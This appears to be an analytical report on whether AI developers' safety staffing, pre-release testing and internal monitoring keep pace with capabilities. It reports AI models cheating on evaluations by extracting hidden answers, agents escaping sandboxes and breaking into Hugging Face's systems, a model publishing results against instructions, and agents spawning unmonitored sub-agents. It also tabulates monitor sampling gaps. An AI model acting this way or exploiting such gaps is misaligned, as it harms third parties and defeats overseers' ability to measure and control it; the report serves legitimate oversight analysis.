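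Anthropic's 6 per cent and the roughly 20 per cent that OpenAI reports for monitoring measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety. Anthropic's figure is the share of its research computing power that goes to safety research. OpenAI's is the ratio of the computing power used to monitor models and agents to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

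Spending would be a simpler measure, and a natural place to look for it is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but that duty does not set a minimum safety budget. American accounting rules require companies to report their research and development spending, but not to break it down by purpose.

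*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing, none of which gives an amount for safety spending. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still holds $131 billion of it, and has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. With that much cash, Anthropic could pay for several times its present safety staff. If it has too few, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of suitable people, slow hiring or a decision to spend the money on something else than a lack of money.

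### Separating growth from level

Few of the public figures have an earlier value to compare with.

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparable earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at four developers, Olson's count | about 373 (March 2026) | none |
| Technical safety staff across the field | about 600 (September 2025) | about 300 (2022) |
| Research share of open roles, Anthropic and OpenAI | 12% and 7% (March 2026) | none |
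| Sales share of open roles, Anthropic and OpenAI | 31% and 28% (March 2026) | 17% and 18% (a year before) |
| Safety share of Anthropic's research computing power | 6% (July 2026) | none |

Errors in definition distort levels more than growth rates. If a count misses half of all safety staff every year, it gives half the true number but the correct growth rate. The most useful comparison is therefore between two dates at one company, using the same definition. The table has no such pair of figures for safety staff or safety spending at any developer. Comparisons between companies are the least reliable, because the counts may include different jobs and teams, and the companies may publish different amounts of their work.

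The share of computing power used for safety is the best candidate for a measure to track in future. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has suggested computing power could play an important part in any agreement to slow AI development, since it is among the easiest research inputs to verify. If the company published safety's share every quarter and outside evaluators checked it, a fall would be hard to explain away as a change of definition.

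If safety research kept a constant share of a developer's computing power, the amount it received would also grow rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. If Anthropic's computing power grew fourfold in a year, in line with its spending, and safety research kept its 6 per cent share, the computing power for that research would also grow fourfold.

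Suppose a developer's safety staff grew by 26 per cent a year, like the field's technical staff since 2022, while its need for review grew 4.6-fold a year, like the world's capacity to run agents. Each person would have to cover about 3.7 times as much work after one year and more than 13 times as much after two. Anthropic's use of Claude to read transcripts suggests that productivity gains of this size are possible in sorting records. They are harder to imagine in work such as designing a week-long test for a new model or deciding whether its results are good enough for release.

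## Has testing before release kept up?

Testing before release is easier to track than staffing because system cards and outside evaluators' reports give dates. It also affects what customers get. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says safety tests help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs.

A testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release. Internal testers can start while the model is still training. Outside testers have to wait until the developer gives them access, so a company can test a model for months itself and still give outsiders only a few days. Most published figures on testing windows are for outside testers.

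### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months of testing, so a week might not have been enough to find them. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

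METR reports that in February 2025 it had access to an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model. Two months later it tested o3 and o4-mini in what it called a "relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It used only simple software to run the models as agents and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. For GPT-5, in August 2025, METR had four weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said greater access and better methods made this evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

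Four private red-teaming firms got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June and released the model to everyone on 9 July. The firms therefore had 23 days before the preview and 36 before general release.

| Model | Release | Testers | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Financial Times' sources | six months |
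| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | one week |
| New OpenAI models | spring 2025 | Financial Times' sources | days, for some under a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | four private red-teaming firms | 36 days |

Testing windows shrank sharply between 2023 and early 2025, though some testers have since had more time. But the rows cover different testers, so they don't form a proper trend, and they all concern OpenAI. Anthropic and Google do not seem to publish comparable figures. The UK institute had no testing window for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

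Six-month testing windows would also be hard to fit with the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and began previewing GPT-5.6 about two months later. A developer that releases a model every two months and tests each one for six months has three models in testing at any time, so it would need three times as many testers as one that tests each model for two months, if the testers work equally hard throughout.

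Another measure is evaluation throughput, the number of model tests of a given depth that testers complete in a period. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluations for 2025, six of them in partnership with the developer. It lists two for 2026, one of GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest GPT-5.6 model) in June and one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. GPT-5.5 is not on the list.

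METR has not run short of work or money, however. In 2026 it also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and took part in three-week attacks on the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR completed fewer release tests while it took on deeper work inside the companies, so a count of evaluations alone would wrongly suggest that its capacity had collapsed.

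### Limited access and rising costs

By July 2026 some testers were again getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios did not name the developers, so it is unclear how common this was. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on requests kept them from running large evaluations before release.

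Suppose a tester wants to run 100 long tasks six times each. Each run takes eight hours, and the connection allows ten runs at once. The tester can complete 30 runs a day, so all 600 take 20 days. If four testers share the connection equally, each needs 80 days and can finish about 37 runs in a five-day window. Doubling the number of runs allowed at once would help as much as doubling the window, so the number of days alone is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

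Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because developers can choose whether to give evaluators access. Evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with them. If Chan is right, outside testing falls short partly because developers leave existing capacity unused.

Cost also limits testing, because longer tests use more computing power. Another problem is that many existing cybersecurity tests are now too easy for the models. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on 63 hacking challenges that it had picked because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7 per cent.

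EquiStamp, an evaluation company, has been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities, since published ones may already be in their training data. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. The test would also soon become outdated, because a responsible tester would report the flaws to the software's makers, who would fix them.

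One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities, but that could mean probing other people's live systems. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, offers a safer alternative. Its FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether models can find and exploit new flaws in current off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges, so the benchmark can still measure plenty of progress. Nobody has to buy flaws for these tests, but someone still has to obtain the products and check each claimed discovery.

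Developers do not appear to publish what they spend on red-teaming. The nearest public figure comes from OpenAI, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. That is about 80 chips running for a year. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, it would cost about $1 million, roughly what one of OpenAI's heaviest agent users spends in a month and a half. OpenAI said it tested these safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, but gave no earlier figure for comparison.

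Public testing budgets are also small compared with developers' own spending. A draft US bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Anthropic now spends about that much on computing in a day. This suggests that developers could afford to give outside testers much more computing power, though it doesn't prove that $100 million is too little, because testing a model should cost far less than building and running it.

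### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure of a model's ability to work alone is its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Testers can estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

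p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The estimate depends on knowing which attempts succeeded, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

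Suppose β is 1 and a model attempts twenty 40-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, fails six and cheats on ten. If cheating counts as failure, the model passes 20 per cent of the tasks, and the formula gives a horizon of 10 hours. If cheating counts as success, it passes 70 per cent and the horizon is 93 hours. If the tester discards the ten cheating attempts, which are half the data, the pass rate is 40 per cent and the horizon is 27 hours.

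METR's real results varied even more. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

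None of these treatments gives the right answer. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a task when it only exploited a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers robust.

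METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but much of the evidence for it came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

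Even with a longer testing window, METR would have needed more long tasks and tasks that are harder to cheat on to solve this problem. The wording of the tasks may also affect how often a model cheats. In the UK institute's own cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12 per cent of samples, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-5.5.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reliable testing before release was becoming harder. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. GPT-5.6 Sol fits both descriptions, since METR also saw it reason about the test environment.

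Even an apparent improvement can be hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The model may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them as often but mention it less.

### More testers and deeper access

Other evidence suggests that outside testing has grown. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) reports that OpenAI, when asked about tests of o3, named the US and UK government institutes and three independent groups. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published results from the UK institute and four independent groups: METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The four red-teaming firms were additional testers, unless some of them are among these groups. CAISI also tested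 the model before its general release.

Some testers also had much deeper access than those who spoke to Axios. The red-teaming firms and the UK institute could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer, and they saw in real time how OpenAI's filters classified each attempt. Real attackers see neither, so these testers could probably find more weaknesses in a day than an attacker.

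The US government also added testing time. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, its first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI started with 20 partners, Quartz (2026) reports, and CAISI ran further tests during the preview. This gave testers 13 more days before the public got the model. OpenAI said it did not favour staggered releases as its usual practice. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that the testing was voluntary and that companies alone decide when to release. A June executive order provides for government access of up to 30 days before release, but this is also voluntary, so the next model is not guaranteed the same delay.

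In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even with these limits, assessors can examine training and monitoring, which testers cannot do when they only have a few days' access to a finished model.

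Legal requirements may eventually make outside evaluators' access less dependent on developers' goodwill. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits of their compliance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). How much these rules help will depend partly on how many days regulators consider adequate.

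### Less testing or faster testing?

A shorter testing window does not have to mean less testing. Cutting the window from six months to one week means testers would have to work about 26 times as fast to do the same amount. Automated tests can sometimes manage this because a developer can run them on more chips at once. OpenAI's 700,000 hours of automated attacks would take about a month on 1,000 chips or a week on 4,000. These figures don't show whether automated testers find the same faults as people.

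Other work has to happen in sequence. When red-teamers find a weakness, the developer has to fix it before they can attack the fixed version. If each round takes a week, a five-week window allows five rounds, while a one-week window allows only one, with no time to test the fix. More testers may find more faults in each round, but they can't test a fix before the developer has made it.

In six hours of expert red-teaming, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that defeats the model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. With more time, the institute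 might have been able to check the final version itself, although Transformer does not say that lack of time was the reason it couldn't.

GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of testing before release. OpenAI's best automated attack at first succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after the company improved the safeguards. OpenAI also fixed everything the private firms found. But the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. Testing before release therefore ended while the institute was still finding serious faults. OpenAI said it would continue testing after launch, which reduces the risk, but customers and the public are exposed to any remaining faults in the meantime.

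On this evidence, shorter testing periods probably do little harm when the tests are fixed sets of questions that computers can run and grade. They do more harm to red-teaming and the search for unexpected abilities, because testers have to try something, study the result and try again.

Some evaluators think that release is the wrong deadline for testing. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should start during training because a misaligned model could do harm then or during internal testing. METR's assessment of internal models at four developers in early 2026 was not tied to any release, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so the testing did not have to fit between a finished model and a launch date.

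## What happened when developers found gaps in monitoring in 2026?

Hobbhahn's worry about harm before release proved justified in July 2026. During OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, agents escaped a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; they were looking for ways to pass the tests.

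### The warnings OpenAI had

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff saw early signs of trouble in late May, when an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission and was exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

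On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and tightened access, but the leaders in charge of the response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert. The next day it connected that activity to the break-in.

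Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alert belongs to the part of the oversight gap written earlier as C − A, capacity that exists but does not result in oversight, because the tool worked and people investigated. More investigators would not have helped if they had given the same advice.

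OpenAI also did not monitor all the training and inference in which models used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly staff use of its most advanced models and the largest runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The company has not said what share it left out, so outsiders can't work out how large the gap was. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish what share of each type of use they monitor.

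OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards the company already used for customers would have prevented the incident. OpenAI had switched these off to measure the models' full hacking ability. A monitor that only watched for attempts to leave the sandbox would not have distorted that measurement the way filters that block hacking would have.

After the incident, OpenAI also found warnings in the records of an earlier training run. Unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on. But the company had improved its monitor with hindsight, so the version it had in May might have missed much of this.

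### The pause and the restrictions on Astra

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents' sandboxes during training. It soon restored a more restricted version, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After that, Fortune (2026) reported, smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

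Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI confined it to more secure environments on 7 August after seeing early signs of its hacking ability. The company also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and testing. Much of the work on Astra stopped until engineers could move it to the new environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

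### What the new monitoring needs

OpenAI now requires its expanded monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each stage of this monitoring needs a different kind of capacity. The small detectors cost more to run as the amount of work increases, and the cost of the larger automated investigators also depends on the number of false alarms. The staff needed to handle the most serious alerts depends on when those alerts arrive as well as how many there are.

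At OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20 per cent, if a developer has T chips and monitors a share f of its work, the number left for the work itself is

W = T / (1 + 0.2f)

If a company with 1,200 chips monitors all its research, 1,000 chips run the research and 200 run the monitoring. If it monitors half, about 1,091 chips run the research. Going from half to full coverage therefore reduces the computing power available for research by about 8 per cent. That is a large reduction for a company short of chips, though OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work.

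OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work, so an agent could continue for an hour even if everyone met the deadlines. An hour is far better than 22 days, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Anthropic's classifier for blocking escapes has no such delay.

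A 30-minute deadline also requires someone to be available at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed continuously takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. OpenAI's alerts go to three teams, so staffing one post on each would take about 13 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Staff who do other work while on call cost less, but they may get several alerts at once.

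Suppose three serious alerts arrive together and the people on call can investigate only one in half an hour. Under OpenAI's rule, they should pause the other two runs. A shortage of investigators then delays research, whereas in an ordinary review queue it would leave alerts unread. This is a good feature because the delays give research managers a reason to ask for more investigators, but they also give managers a reason to press for quick dismissals. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

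The rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June. Responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a false positive. If the system had given the alert its highest priority, they would have been expected to pause the run.

Better-behaved models would reduce these teams' workload. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. If that held in real use, the same staff could cover about twice as many tasks. OpenAI cautions that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what its alignment results can show.

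### Where the computing power went

In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the allocation of GPUs (AI chips) to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

OpenAI did not publish the number of chips, but these percentages imply how the work was divided. If Astra-class models had A chips before the restriction and other models had B, then

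0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of the chips to about 11 per cent, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

The 59.2 per cent was in addition to a sharp drop in reinforcement learning after the July shutdown. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in Astra-class experiments had gone to testing the new safety and security measures. Some of the work that stopped may therefore have been safety testing, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the restrictions slowed efforts to make Astra more capable.

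OpenAI takes the shift as evidence that computing power under new controls moves to other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work. Moving the chips gave OpenAI time to secure Astra but only slightly reduced the amount of training it had to monitor, because a model as capable as Sol needs monitoring whenever it uses tools in training.

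### An earlier pause over a long-running model

OpenAI had already paused one model before the Hugging Face incident. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and gave to a limited group of staff. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up. It then published its results on a public website, although its users had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI's tests before internal use had not revealed the problem.

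The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something users would not have approved. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

This kind of monitoring can take a lot of compute in long sessions. A monitor that rereads the whole record after each of n steps reads n(n + 1)/2 steps in total. That is 5,050 for a 100-step session and 500,500 for a 1,000-step session, so a session ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much reading. Checking only every 50 steps would cut the total for the 1,000-step session to 10,500, but the model could then take up to 50 steps before the monitor noticed a problem. OpenAI has not said how often its monitor rereads a session.

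OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards. The replays are weaker evidence than the weeks of use because OpenAI had designed the new safeguards in response to those same failures.

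OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Limited access and close monitoring had worked for the long-running model while agents elsewhere in the company were escaping their tests.

### Anthropic's unmonitored agents

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a monitoring gap that the company found by accident. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and also ran unmonitored. Staff discovered the agents when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

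Even where Anthropic did monitor, it often checked only a small sample of requests. The table gives each published sampling rate and the number of requests an agent would have to make for a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic sampled at least one. These request counts hold if Anthropic samples requests independently and at random.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Requests for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
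| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | all | 1 |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 14 |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 3 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 347 |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 |

Low rates may be enough to catch a habit that an agent repeats thousands of times, but they are almost useless against a single destructive act. A second filter then narrows what people see. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A few researchers can then read the results, but they miss some of what the first monitor caught.

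Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters. On 31 August Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

The clearest case of reviewers failing to keep up came earlier in the year, when Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which models learn, faster than it could check them. People had to decide on every environment that the automatic review flagged, and by spring they were falling behind. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

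Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. But this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most evaluations, the company reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look, and only then did it find three cases in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests.

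### Late repair or working safeguard?

One interpretation is that both companies built capacity only after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI's case is the stronger evidence for this. By 18 August, four weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI had a new monitoring system in place and had published an estimate of its cost. If it could do that in four weeks, it could probably have widened its monitoring before July, at least in part. However, the incident made the work easier to justify and gave engineers examples of what to look for.

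The other reading is that the companies' safeguard worked, because they slowed development until oversight caught up. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety, and that he expected confidence in safety to "increasingly set the pace" of progress (quoted by SmarterX). The restrictions on Astra fit this reading better than the July pause does, since OpenAI imposed them before Astra had caused any known incident. Anthropic's April freeze also fits, although a backlog had already formed by then.

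Development waited for oversight in August, but OpenAI had let the tests resume on 7 July without understanding what had gone wrong. Each company also decided for itself whether to slow down. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic was insisting that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Yet by the end of August, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

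The incidents in the summer of 2026 show that two leading developers had serious gaps in monitoring coverage at the same time, but not that oversight systematically lags capability. Companies may simply be finding more gaps because they are searching harder, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. The public list of incidents is also incomplete. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

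That summer, the companies expanded automated monitoring within weeks once they made it a priority. Human review took longer to expand, and at the end of August some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments still needed manual review.

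## How do growth, lead times and queues produce a shortfall?

When a developer has to order review capacity months ahead, simple arithmetic shows how large a shortfall can become and which part of it comes from the wait for new staff.

### Ordering capacity nine months ahead

Suppose a team has 100 hours of review to do each week, demand doubles every nine months, and new capacity takes nine months to add. Capacity the team orders today will arrive when demand is 200 hours a week.

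A planner who orders enough for today's demand will have 100 hours of capacity by then, half of what the team will need. A second planner sees that demand rose from 50 to 100 hours over the past nine months, assumes it will rise by another 50, and orders 150 hours, which covers three quarters of the need. A third expects demand to double again and orders 200 hours, which covers all of it. The lead time is the same for all three, so it cannot explain why two of them fall short.

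Expecting exponential growth doesn't help enough if the rate is wrong. If demand in fact doubles every six months, it reaches 283 hours, and the 200 hours ordered on the nine-month forecast cover about 71 per cent. For a lead time of T months, a forecast doubling time of f months and a true doubling time of d months,

coverage = 2^(T/f − T/d)

When f equals d, the exponent is zero and coverage is complete, however long the lead time. When they differ, a longer lead time makes the exponent larger. The table repeats the example for other lead times. The straight-line planner always projects forward the increase over a past period of the same length as the lead time.

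| Lead time | Plan for today's demand | Straight line | Correct exponential | Nine-month forecast, six-month reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 9 months | 50% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
| 18 months | 25% | 44% | 100% | 50% |

Lead time alone therefore does not cause a lag, but a longer lead time magnifies the effect of misjudging the growth rate. With a three-month lead time, even the straight-line planner comes close to the capacity needed. Overestimating growth leads to a surplus. If demand doubles only every 12 months, the planner who expected it to double every nine will have 19 per cent too much capacity.

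A planner who keeps using the straight-line rule will always cover 75 per cent of demand, while the shortfall doubles every nine months, from 50 hours to 100 to 200. The planner could cancel this systematic lag by always ordering a third more than the rule gives, but the correction would stop working as soon as the growth rate changed.

Steady hiring also fails eventually, even for a team that starts with plenty of spare capacity. Suppose a team has 200 hours of capacity for 100 hours of work. Its work doubles every nine months, while hiring adds 100 hours of capacity over the same period. After 18 months it has 400 hours of each, and from then on it falls behind. Naito proves that this happens whenever work grows by a constant percentage and capacity by a constant amount.

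Naito also shows that a one-off improvement postpones overload by surprisingly little. If demand doubles every nine months, doubling a fixed team delays overload by nine months, and a filter that permanently removes 95 per cent of the work delays it by about 39 months. If demand doubled every 18 months instead, each delay would be twice as long.

### How queues form before a team is full

Cases can pile up even when a team has more capacity than work, because they arrive irregularly and some come in while everyone is busy. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, connects the size of the pile to the delay:

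number of cases in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

In almost any queue that isn't growing or shrinking over the long run, the average time from arrival to decision equals the average number of open cases divided by the arrival rate. If 200 cases arrive each week and the team has 300 open on average, a case takes an average of a week and a half. A manager can therefore estimate the delay from these two counts, without timing individual cases.

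To predict the delay in advance, a planner needs a model of how cases arrive and how long they take. In the simplest one, with a single reviewer who is busy a share ρ of the time, a case waits on average

ρ/(1 − ρ) service times

before the reviewer starts on it, where a service time is the average time one case takes. The wait is 4 service times at 80 per cent utilisation, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent. For half-hour cases, that is two hours, four and a half hours and nine and a half hours.

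The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the reviewer takes them in order and never drops one. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. Utilisation must also stay below 100 per cent for long enough that the averages settle. At or above 100 per cent, the queue keeps growing and never reaches a stable average.

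Alerts about AI agents will often break these assumptions. One malfunctioning agent may set off dozens of alerts at once, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version that allows for any pattern of review times:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × service time

c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It equals 1 when review times are exponentially distributed, and the formula then reduces to the simple one. Compared with that case, the wait would be half as long if every review took the same time (c² = 0) and two and a half times as long if c² were 4.

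A tool that saves time on average can therefore lengthen the queue. Suppose a reviewer takes exactly one hour per case by hand. With an AI draft, the reviewer needs only half an hour, but one case in twenty comes back and takes another six hours to fix. The average time per case falls from 60 minutes to 48, but if six cases arrive every ten hours, the average wait rises from 45 minutes to about 81. If nine arrive every ten hours, a reviewer working by hand is close to overload, and the tool cuts the average wait from 4.5 hours to 3.8.

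Queues matter most where there is a deadline, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm. If one investigator needs ten minutes per alert on average and is busy 80 per cent of the time, the simple model predicts that about 55 per cent of alerts will take longer than 30 minutes to resolve. If the investigator is busy 50 per cent of the time, 22 per cent will.

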